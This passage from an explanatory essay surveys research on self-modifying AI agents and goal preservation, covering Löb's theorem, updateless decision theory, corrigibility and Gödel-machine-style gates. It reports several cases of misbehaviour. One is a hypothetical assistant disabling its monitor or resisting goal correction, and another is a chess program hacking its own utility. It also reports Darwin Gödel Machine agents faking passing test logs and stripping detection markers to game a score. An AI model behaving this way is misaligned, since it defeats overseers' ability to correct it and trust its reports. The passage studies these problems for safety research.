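| After one rewrite | *T*₁ | One that uses *T*₀ |
| After two rewrites | *T*₀ | None |

Three theories therefore allow two rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of starting at *T*₇, which allows seven, and find this unsatisfactory.

In 2016, one of twelve people who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy suggested starting with enough levels. A billion levels would last almost 32 years for an assistant that rewrote itself every second. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that this helps "in a sense" but does not address the underlying problem. He explained that MIRI didn't plan to run such agents and was using the obstacle to find out what was missing from theories of reasoning.

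Both positions are reasonable, but a sponsor who wanted a working assistant should side with the reviewer. The drawbacks are that every successor has a weaker theory than its parent, and that two assistants at the same level can't rely on each other's proofs. The levels might also run out faster than the number of rewrites suggests. If the assistant needs a new level to trust itself after each job, a billion levels will last 1,000 days at a million jobs a day, though the designers could choose a larger number.

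### The procrastination paradox

Another approach is an endless chain in which each agent trusts the next, with no countdown. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's paper includes one, known as Marcello's Waterfall. This kind of trust leads to a different failure, which Yudkowsky named the procrastination paradox.

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts its future self's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that it is fine to wait. Its future self reasons in the same way, as does every agent after that, so nobody ever presses the button.

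The reasoning fails because each agent relies on the next and no agent comes last. A deadline would fix this. If the button has to be pressed within ten steps, the agent at step ten must press it because no agent follows, so the earlier agents can safely wait.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle protects an ordinary agent from the paradox. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. Any way around the obstacle must therefore avoid bringing back the paradox. They add that the paradox requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, and that a system that used probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same problem.

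Trust is safer when the goal is to keep something true at every moment. Fallenstein and Soares cite an infinite sequence of sound theories, *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, in which each theory proves that certain theorems of the next one are true. An agent can move up this sequence indefinitely, so it can approve any number of rewrites. The trusted theorems must have the form "at every time, X holds", where a computer could check X at any given time. "The monitor is on at every step" has this form in a computable model of the servers.

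This works because a false claim of that kind has a counterexample that a computer could find. A theory that proved the false claim could also prove the counterexample, and would contradict itself. So the agent only needs to know that its successor's theory is consistent. "The button will eventually get pressed" doesn't have this form, since no finite wait can refute it, so the agent has no general justification for relying on its successor's proof of it.

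Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare total rewards, as long as later rewards count for less. For example, if each step counts half as much as the one before, all the steps after the tenth together count only as much as the tenth. An agent can then compare two plans by looking at longer and longer finite stretches. But some goals have no suitable form, and the agent still has to change its theory each time to trust what comes next.

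### Model polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also includes a method called parametric polymorphism, later known as model polymorphism. It keeps the countdown but does not fix the starting number, so an agent proves a result for every possible starting number at once.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) works out a version for HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Its example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. The system accepts a new version *v* only with a proof that, for every number *t*, Safe(*t*, *v*) holds if there are *t* levels of trust. Each level of trust is an extra assumption about sets and has the same role as an added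 axiom in the chain of theories.

HOL4 can show that if such a proof exists, Safe(*t*, *v*) is true, given *t* + 1 levels. Moving from "provable" to "true" therefore uses one level. Suppose the designers want the original system to stay safe for three updates and assume three levels. After the first update, two updates remain. The new version came with a proof that two levels are enough for those two updates, and trusting that proof uses the third level. Each update uses one level but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so the remaining levels are still enough. The argument is the same for three million updates, and every version can require the same kind of proof from the next.

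This approach requires a strong assumption about infinite sets. Each level needs a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual ways of building bigger ones. Allowing for any number of updates requires infinitely many of these. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity, would supply them all, and that set theorists often assume one exists. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that one does. The safety of a file would depend on this assumption, but a sponsor should worry much more about mistakes in the description of the computer.

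Fallenstein and Kumar put the idea into HOL4 with about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proofs. They built a copy of HOL inside HOL, and a tool for proving that a statement means the same inside the copy as outside it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), they met difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious. The worst one came from a feature of HOL that lets one definition cover many types of object.

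They didn't build the operating system. One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers complained that the paper had no case study and didn't seem to include a working proof checker inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need. Soares agreed, and reported in 2016 that the follow-up project had been slow and run into many practical problems.

Model polymorphism also rules out some kinds of trust. *Vingean Reflection* illustrates this with an agent that faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent knows that its copy takes only actions it has proved safe, but it can't save time by relying on the copy's choice, because model polymorphism lets it trust a copy about future decisions but not about the present one. One commenter thought this was good, because an agent that could reason that way might be told that it was about to take some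 harmful action and conclude that the action must be safe. The workshop account was then changed to require that the copy had reached its decision independently.

Most of the agents also can't trust their own notes. Suppose an agent proves a theorem, writes only the theorem in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, since that would again be step 2. Writing down the whole proof would solve this but require more storage and checking. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting an agent act on "I proved *P*", or "I proved that I proved *P*", as if it were *P*. That helps with the notebook but not with the copy or the original obstacle.

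These examples show how hard it would be to write a win condition for a prize in this area. By the time of the workshop, model polymorphism had solved the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox as researchers had stated them, but the researchers weren't satisfied and had trouble explaining why. A sponsor who had offered a prize for solving those two problems would have had to pay for a method that its own experts considered inadequate. Researchers used the notebook and copy examples to try to state what was missing.

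### Giving up a condition

Löb's theorem needs all three conditions, so another option is to give one up. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for logics of knowledge and belief, in which the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" instead of "*T* proves". Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true. They also assume or imply introspection, meaning that when an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. If the agent can also reason about sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem applies, and the agent "knows" every statement, including false ones.

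Ahrenbach proposes two logics that block the proof at line 5 by dropping introspection. In both, knowledge is true and implies belief, and beliefs are consistent. In the first, an agent believes a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim. The second requires only that what the agent knows does not rule this out. The drawback of both is that an agent may know or believe something without being aware that it does, though Ahrenbach considers this realistic for people.

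An agent that acts on proofs can't give up introspection in the same way. A proof of *P* in *T* can be checked by calculation, so introspection holds for any ordinary theory, whether or not the designers want it. Ahrenbach describes how an agent's knowledge should behave, but not how to build such an agent or how it would approve a successor.

There is a more serious problem, which doesn't involve introspection. Let *S* be the sentence "I don't know *S*".

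1. If the agent knew *S*, then *S* would be true, and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know *S*.
2. That is what *S* means, so the logic has proved *S*.
3. The agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows *S*, which contradicts step 1.

The philosopher Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. It uses only the truth of knowledge and the checking condition, which both of Ahrenbach's logics keep. The logics are therefore consistent only if they exclude the sentence, but Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humans or advanced AI must be able to handle self-reference. He defines "Löb safe" precisely and proves that his logics meet the definition. A prize that used this definition as its win condition would have gone to a logic that fails for a different reason.

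### Do real systems need any of this?

Today's AI systems don't choose actions by proving theorems, and critics have long doubted that Löb's theorem is relevant to such systems. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers expected AI agents to use logic when it was useful but to rely mostly on rules of thumb. Another thought the problem would probably disappear for systems that weighed probabilities and judged their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use.

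Soares largely agreed. He wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. But he argued that if rules of thumb approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work very well either. He wanted to know what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that fails.

Yudkowsky compared the research to chess, arguing that someone who couldn't describe perfect play even with unlimited computing power would be too confused about the game to write a practical chess program. He admitted that nobody could be certain the comparison held. A commenter replied that there might be 10 billion equally plausible models of how AI will work, so research on any one of them had a tiny chance of being useful. Yudkowsky answered that a first formal model is worth having even if it is wrong, because people can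 then state exactly what it fails to do.

The chess comparison doesn't show that a language model will have trouble with Löb's theorem. The procrastination paradox is better evidence that the difficulty extends beyond logic, because it also affected a system based on probabilities. The commenter's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2013, because the leading systems are language models that nobody designed to reason in a formal theory. However, language models can now write proofs that a computer can check, which makes it more practical to require a proof for each change to a system's code.

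A sponsor that adopted that requirement could avoid the Löbian obstacle by keeping part of the system fixed. Fallenstein and Kumar describe this option for their operating system. Each new version must come with a proof that it will behave safely until the next replacement, and must leave the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged. The designers then need to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that their conclusions are true. They can do this in a stronger theory, so no version has to prove its own theory sound.

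A reviewer suggested letting an agent improve only some of its parts. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and "quickly found that it doesn't help". He gave no details, and his reply makes most sense for an agent that can change every part of itself. For a system with a fixed checker, Fallenstein and Kumar's example seems a good answer to him.

A system with a fixed core can't correct mistakes in that core. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement proposed an AI with fixed reasoning and a fixed goal but changeable beliefs, and also noticed that a goal makes sense only in terms of certain beliefs, which can change. If the coding assistant looks up which program is "the monitor" in a database, someone could change its goal in practice by editing the database.

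Designers can relax the restriction slightly. Milawa, a program for checking proofs, lets users replace its entire checker if they prove that the old checker could also have proved everything the new one accepts. The new checker can be faster but can't prove anything new.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar idea to programs that change the rules by which they run. A gate, ideally a small and trusted mechanical check, accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification. In the paper's main example, the gate requires a proof that the change leaves existing results the same. A programmer gave meaning to expressions that use a number as a function, so that (2 3 4) equaled 24. The gate accepted this change because 1 + 2 still equaled 3, but it rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

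The gate's policy can change too, but only through another gate one level up, and the small program that checks the proofs stays fixed at every level. Amin's guarantee is also narrower than a guarantee that goals are preserved. The gate could accept a change that gave the coding assistant a new command for switching off its monitor, because every existing program could still produce the same results.

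## Goal preservation in agents that weigh probabilities

An agent that can act on an estimate of how well it expects its successor to do doesn't need a proof about it. Most theories of rational choice work this way. The agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, called its utility. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by probability.

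The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that such an agent would normally want to keep its goals. It judges a change of goals by the goals it has now, and a future self with different goals will probably do less to achieve its current ones. Suppose the coding assistant from the invented prize has the goal of keeping the monitor running, and someone offers to rewrite it so that it tries to finish as many jobs as possible instead.

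| Option | Time the monitor runs | Jobs finished per day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 99% | 1 million |
| Accept the rewrite | 60% | 1.5 million |

The rewritten assistant would count the change as a success because it finishes more jobs. But the assistant decides before the rewrite, when it cares only about the monitor, so it refuses.

### When the argument fails

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the goal or decision rule it will use at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, a future with utility 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An assistant that expects to keep the monitor on 99%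 of the time expects a total of 9.9.

Whether the agent keeps its goals depends on how it calculates this total.

| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Decision rule it expects to follow later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Either rule | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present rule | May rewrite itself by accident |
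| Realistic | Its present goals | The rule it will have by then | Makes only harmless rewrites |

A hedonistic assistant can adopt a goal that gives every outcome a utility of 1, which raises its total from 9.9 to 10. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 forever. The program then gains nothing by playing well, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive.

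An ignorant assistant calculates as if its current rule will keep making its decisions however it changes its code. It expects 9.9 with or without the rewrite, so it might accept one that ruins it. A realistic assistant accounts for the rewrite's effect. If the monitor runs 60% of the time, it expects only 6 with the rewrite, so it refuses.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best possible policy will switch only to policies that do equally well by its original goals. Suppose the agent has chosen well so far, and one possible successor would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so picking that successor would lower its expected total utility. It therefore picks a successor that acts well after every observation, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Hibbard had proved an earlier version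 in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement, while Everitt and colleagues also cover agents that break ties arbitrarily.

Under the theorem, an agent could still tamper with its inputs. The chess program could keep its goal and alter the game software to report that it had won. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite would do and can find the best policy, so it never has to trust a successor whose decisions it can't foresee. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff encountered the problem with Löb's theorem when an agent did have to trust such a successor.

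### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that weighs probabilities still has to avoid contradicting itself. Let *S* be the sentence "my probability for *S* is below 50%". If the agent gives *S* a probability below 50% and knows this, then *S* is true and should have a probability of 100%. If it gives *S* 50% or more and knows this, then *S* is false and should have a probability of 0%. An agent with exact knowledge of its own probabilities therefore can't give *S* any probability without contradicting itself.

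In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues proposed that an agent should know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

An agent that gives φ a probability of 70% is then certain that this probability lies between 69% and 71%, and also between 69.99% and 70.01%, but it need not be certain that it is exactly 70%. The sentence *S* now gets a probability of exactly 50%. The agent knows that its probability for *S* is extremely close to 50% but not whether it is below 50%, and gives even odds that it is.

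An agent that satisfies the principle has more self-trust than a consistent formal theory can have. Such a theory can't prove that it never proves 0 = 1, but the agent is certain that its probability for 0 = 1 is below one in a million.

Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to show that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. For any candidate assignment, they considered every coherent assignment (one that obeys the laws of probability and logic) that describes the candidate correctly. The candidate satisfies the principle if it is itself one of these assignments.

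If the candidate gives the sentence *S* a probability of 30%, a correct description gives it 100%. If the candidate gives it 80%, a correct description gives it 0%. At exactly 50%, a correct description can give *S* any probability. A graph of the description's probability against the candidate's therefore runs along the top, drops vertically at 50% and continues along the bottom. It crosses the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, at 50%. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for infinitely many dimensions guarantees such a crossing for all sentences together. One of the theorem's conditions is that any mixture of two correct descriptions is also a correct description. This holds because if two assignments both give something a probability of 100%, any mixture of them does too.

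No computer can calculate these probabilities. A coherent assignment gives 100% to everything arithmetic proves and 0% to everything it refutes. A program that could calculate these probabilities even roughly could separate provable statements from refutable ones, which logicians have shown no program can do in every case. So the result shows that this kind of self-trust is consistent, but not that any machine could have it.

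### Logical inductors

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a computable alternative called a logical inductor. It works like a market. Each day it sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in a growing list of sentences, and a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. The price serves as the sentence's probability. The prices must prevent any trader with a quickly computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

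Suppose the market kept pricing sentences like "this distant digit of pi is a 7" at 30%. A trader could sell shares in many of them and profit steadily as computers worked out the digits. The inductor therefore has to learn to price them at about 10%, unless some quick method predicts the digits better.

By the same reasoning, an inductor learns to trust its later estimates. If today's prices kept differing from what the inductor expects next month's prices to be, a trader could exploit the gap. Today's estimate of a quantity therefore approaches today's expectation of next month's estimate. But this holds only in the long run, and the theory doesn't specify when the gap will be small.

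Researchers have tried to prove tiling from this kind of trust. In one early result, an inductor chooses between two actions each day. It eventually expects its own choices over the next few days to do at least as well as any list of actions that a fast program could produce in advance. Such a list can't react to events, so the result doesn't cover a successor that observes the world before it acts.

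The proof also assumes that the inductor's estimates eventually become reliable after every possible recent history of a fixed length, including histories in which it did things it would never do. This assumption can fail because an inductor gets no feedback on actions it doesn't take, so it is bad at estimating what they would achieve. Rewriting its own code may well be such an action. Longer histories make the assumption harder to satisfy. With two possible actions each day, there are 1,024 histories of 10 days and more than a million of 20 days. If the length keeps increasing, so does the number of histories, and there may never be a day when the estimates are good for all of them.

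*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* avoids long histories by looking only one step ahead. It assumes that the agent can calculate what any rival policy would do next. If a rival policy has a better move, the agent can copy that move without adopting the whole policy. This is a good argument against many rewrites, but the proof fails if the agent sometimes acts at random to learn about its options. Without those random actions, its estimates for actions it never takes become increasingly meaningless.

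The attempt also assumes that the agent can suppose some fact about its later choice and still trust its later estimates. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences. The author replied that the proof needed this trust only for facts the agent would learn in time, but later became less confident of this.

### An agent that decides as if in advance

*Understanding Trust* ignores the limits of computation and studies when an ideal agent would have no reason to rewrite itself. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

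Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $100, but only if you would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once you see heads, paying loses you $10, so an agent that looks only at its present situation refuses. Before the toss, however, a commitment to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so an ordinary agent that knew about the game in advance would want to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent would pay without being rewritten.

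UDT 1.1, one version of the theory, picks a complete plan for every situation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues give a short proof that, if only outward behaviour affects the results, it never strictly prefers a plan that includes self-modification. Any such plan has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modification. The researchers found this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything at the start and never has to trust a later decision.

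### The main theorem

Their main theorem is about UDT 1.0, which considers one decision at a time and is uncertain about the others. It never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, provided that five assumptions hold:

- Fairness: a rewrite that forces a later choice is worth exactly as much as an action that looks the same but changes nothing, given that the agent will make that later choice anyway.
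- Limited self-modification: each rewrite fixes the agent's response to one other situation, and that response is not another rewrite.
- Faith in the best choice: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later choice belongs to the best combination" as from the best combination it could name.
- Coordination: the agent is certain that the later choice that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination.
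- Self-knowledge: the agent is certain that it will make the later choice by the same decision rule, though it need not know what it will choose.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an attempt to weaken these conditions, points out that the theorem also requires the agent to have a coherent prior (initial probabilities that obey the laws of probability) and logical omniscience (knowledge of every logical consequence of its beliefs).

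Suppose the coding assistant has to write a log today, and tomorrow someone will ask it to pause the monitor. The table shows how much each combination of choices is worth to the assistant.

| Today's choice | Refuse tomorrow | Agree tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Write a full log | 10 | 4 |
| Write a brief log | 7 | 6 |

The assistant could also write a brief log while secretly adding code that forces it to refuse tomorrow. The proof compares this rewrite with ordinary actions in six steps.

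1. By fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as writing a brief log and refusing tomorrow anyway, which is 7.
2. Switching to the best ordinary action today can only help. A full log with refusal tomorrow is worth 10.
3. Switching to the best response tomorrow can't hurt either. Here that response is still to refuse, so the value stays at 10.
4. By faith, the assistant expects at least 10 from writing a full log today and making whichever choice belongs to the best combination tomorrow.
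5. By coordination, that choice is also the one that looks best on its own.
6. By self-knowledge, the assistant will make that choice without any rewrite. Simply writing a full log is therefore worth at least 10.

The rewrite is worth only 7, less than the 10 for the ordinary action, so the assistant has no reason to make it. A rewrite that looked like writing a full log would also be worth 10. The theorem allows such ties, so the assistant might make a rewrite that gained it nothing.

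### What happens without each assumption

Without fairness, someone could give the assistant a reason to edit its code by paying it a bonus for doing so. A critic of updateless decision theory gave a less obvious example. Suppose a person can program an AI today to take some action in 1,000 years, or leave the decision to the superintelligence that the AI will have become. An updateless agent considers what its choice implies about the choices of similar agents. The person's decision is mostly evidence about what other people decide, while the superintelligence's is mostly evidence about what other superintelligences decide. The two decisions could therefore have different values even if they lead to the same action.

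Without the limit on self-modification, the proof doesn't cover a rewrite that changes many responses or starts a chain of further rewrites. This is a large gap in practice, because retraining a language model can change its response to a vast number of situations at once. Demski and colleagues think a much looser limit would be enough, but they expect some limit to remain because an agent can't observe all the effects of a permanent change in any finite time.

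If the assistant lacks faith in its later choice, it may want to make that choice now. Suppose it expects a value of only 8 from writing a full log and leaving tomorrow's decision open, because it might misjudge the request. If a rewrite that also forces refusal is worth 10, it should make the rewrite. Demski and colleagues compare the faith assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

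An agent can fail to coordinate with itself even in a simple game. An experimenter asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green $2. It therefore presses red, although rewriting the agent so that it had to press green the other time would let it earn $10.

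For example, self-knowledge fails if the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that a bug will make it agree tomorrow. Writing a full log is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, which is less than the 10 it would get by forcing itself to refuse.

An agent that isn't coherent and omniscient might value one description of a plan at 10 and another at 8 because it hasn't worked out that they describe the same plan. The steps of the proof that replace one description with another would then fail. Some of those steps also require the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest using Christiano and colleagues' framework for this, but note that it can't be computed in practice.

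### Do the assumptions do all the work?

A sceptic could say that the theorem comes close to assuming what it proves. An agent has a reason to bind its later self if it expects that self to choose badly, and the faith and coordination assumptions rule out most such cases. Demski and colleagues similarly criticise a simpler theorem in their own paper for resting on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's decisions are good. The main theorem improves on this by dividing that assumption into parts that other researchers can examine separately, but these are still strong assumptions.

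Demski replied to the critic who gave the superintelligence example that every tiling argument depends on assumptions, so researchers should ask under what conditions a property tiles, not whether it does. He treats such theorems as sanity checks. If a decision theory recommends its own replacement even in easy cases, it is probably flawed, but a theory that passes this check may still fail in harder cases.

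That defends the research well, but it doesn't solve a sponsor's problem. If a foundation offered a prize for "a proof that an agent keeps its decision rule", the few lines about UDT 1.1 would arguably win it. The foundation would have to list the assumptions entrants could use. Since a proof checker can't decide whether a real assistant meets those assumptions, someone would have to judge that separately.

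### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* begins with agents whose faith in their later choices is slightly wrong. If the shortfall is at most ε and the other assumptions hold, no rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε, so the error doesn't grow over the course of the proof. In the log example, the assistant expected 8 where it could have had 10, so it would value a rewrite at most 2 above the best ordinary action.

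The next step is to let the agent learn from repeated decisions, so that its average error approaches zero. But large errors can still continue if they become rare enough. An agent that made a bad rewrite on days 1, 10, 100 and so on would make only seven in its first million days. If an assistant is able to permanently disable its monitor, a single bad rewrite could lead it to do so.

The learning agent also needs other conditions. In one version, its choice in one situation must carry no information about its choice in another. That excludes many of the problems that motivated updateless decision theory, such as the two buttons. Another version drops this condition but requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. The coding assistant, for example, would have to go on agreeing to pause the monitor from time to time. Everitt and colleagues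 point out that exploration also usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

Demski and colleagues hope to replace their ideal agent with one based on a logical inductor. But an updateless agent relies on its initial probabilities, and a logical inductor's are almost arbitrary because it hasn't yet done much computation. They want the agent to use what it learns later whenever doing so helps.

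Demski and colleagues illustrate this by changing the game with the predictor so that the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay only if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. Demski and colleagues list extra conditions that they think would make an inductor reason this way, but they have not proved a tiling theorem for inductors.

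Demski, writing as abramdemski (2025), credits Garrabrant with the idea for a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which separate instances of an updateless agent can communicate. Communication could help with the two buttons if, for example, the first instance could tell the second to press green. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he used the AI model Claude 4 to help work out later drafts.

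Demski has since put less emphasis on perfecting decision theory, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. He now models the progress of human knowledge as one logical inductor and that of AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other. This may be more useful to a sponsor than a theorem about an agent's trust in itself, because people have to decide whether to trust the system before it starts to rewrite itself.

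### Keeping a mistaken goal

All these results describe agents that preserve whatever goal they start with. Suppose the designers of the coding assistant realise they should have asked for a monitor that catches problems, not just one that keeps running. The corrected assistant would restart the monitor for updates, so the monitor would run 95% of the time instead of 99%. The correction makes things worse by the standard of the old goal, so the assistant has a reason to resist it.

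Everitt and colleagues list this as a weakness of realistic agents. They add that an agent designed to gradually learn its goal may want to stop learning, because it judges further changes by its current goal. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems can eventually help here too. They describe corrigibility as a form of trust in which the AI does not want to interfere when people try to modify it.

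Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, the 2025 paper that won one of Harms's retroactive prizes, more directly changes how an agent scores its options. For each option, the agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block all updates to its goal without losing any reward by doing so. It then receives that predicted reward when it accepts updates. Suppose the assistant has these two options.

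| Option | Reward if updates are possible | Predicted reward if blocking updates were free |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job normally | 40 | 100 |
| Disable the update system, then do the job | 90 | 90 |

An ordinary agent gives doing the job normally a score of 40 and disabling the update system a score of 90, so it disables the system. Hudson's agent gives doing the job normally a score of 100 and disabling the system a score of 90, so it does the job. Its score is calculated as if no update will interfere, so it gains nothing by spending effort to prevent one. It still has a reason to do the job well, because better work raises the predicted reward.

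The method depends on accurately predicting what would happen if the agent could block updates, which the designers don't want it to do in normal use. It also can't make a bad update good. Hudson describes one extension that passes corrigibility on to any new agents the agent creates, and another that discourages the agent from deliberately changing its own goals. Experiments in two gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares, suggest that an agent can learn such a goal. However, a large language model might learn something that only resembles it during training.

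## What an automatic check on self-modification can and cannot guarantee

An agent with good reason to keep its goals may still misjudge the effects of rewriting itself, so its developers may want an automatic check on each change. A gate is a check that always halts and either accepts or rejects the change. It can require a proof that the change helps or run the new version on tests.

### The Gödel machine

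*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. One part of the program does its ordinary work, while another searches for a rewrite and a proof that running it now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the rewards it can earn and whatever the designers know about its environment. When the search succeeds, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

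If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite would bring the coding assistant from the invented prize a total utility of 100, but the assistant can expect 120 if it waits for a better one. An assistant with true axioms can't prove that rewriting now is better, so it waits. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice at the time by its own utility function, if its axioms are consistent. The axioms also have to be true, because consistent axioms can still describe the hardware wrongly.

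Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to pass up any improvement it can't prove worthwhile. Some proofs should be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove the rewrite worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of either option.

Most useful changes to an AI system are harder to assess. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests, which might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the task and the language model's training. Nobody has axioms from which to derive whether it will help. Löb's theorem is another obstacle when the new version would itself act on proofs.

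The search can also take far too long. Schmidhuber's original version tries programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs less time. If there are ten possible instructions, each extra instruction divides a program's share of the time by ten, so a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10^20. On a computer that runs a billion steps a second, the search could take more than 3,000 years to reach that program's first step. Today's AI models can search for proofs much more efficiently, but they can't prove anything that requires a missing axiom.

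### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine began with one coding agent, a simple program that used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read and edit files. The machine then ran for 80 rounds, each with four steps.

1. The system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent read the records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code.
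3. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored lower than its parent.

The language model and the rules for picking agents stayed fixed, so only the agents' tools and working methods changed. The table shows the share of tasks solved on two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real problems in software projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages.

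| Test | Original agent | Best new agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Most of the gains carried over to a different benchmark or model, so they weren't just tricks for passing one test. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a check that accepted only measured improvements would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

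The system also gamed one of its checks. Its agents sometimes faked the output of a tool they had never run, such as a log in which every test passed. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own summary, reports that the system later took one such log as evidence that its changes worked.

Zhang and colleagues then used the system to reduce faked tool use. They added special markers to the records of real tool use, and treated a marker in the model's own text as a sign that it was faking. Agents could score up to 2. One reached 1.67 with a partial but honest fix. Another removed the markers, against instructions, so the detector had nothing left to find. It scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, and would have won a prize for the highest score.

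The researchers caught this because the archive recorded every change to the code. They had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and report that the agents cheated this way more often when the functions were not hidden.

Later systems have also relied on tests. For example, the Huxley-Gödel Machine measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude that practical systems have replaced Schmidhuber's guarantees with statistical approximations.

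### Why no gate can be right about every change

A better detector might have stopped that trick, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate can avoid every mistake. They call a gate sound if it accepts only changes that make the program better, and complete if it accepts all such changes. In logic, by contrast, a theory is sound if everything it proves is true.

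Their first theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete. The proof uses a simple score, which is 1 if a program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Here the present program, *p*, outputs 0 and so scores 0. A proposed replacement, *q*, works as follows.

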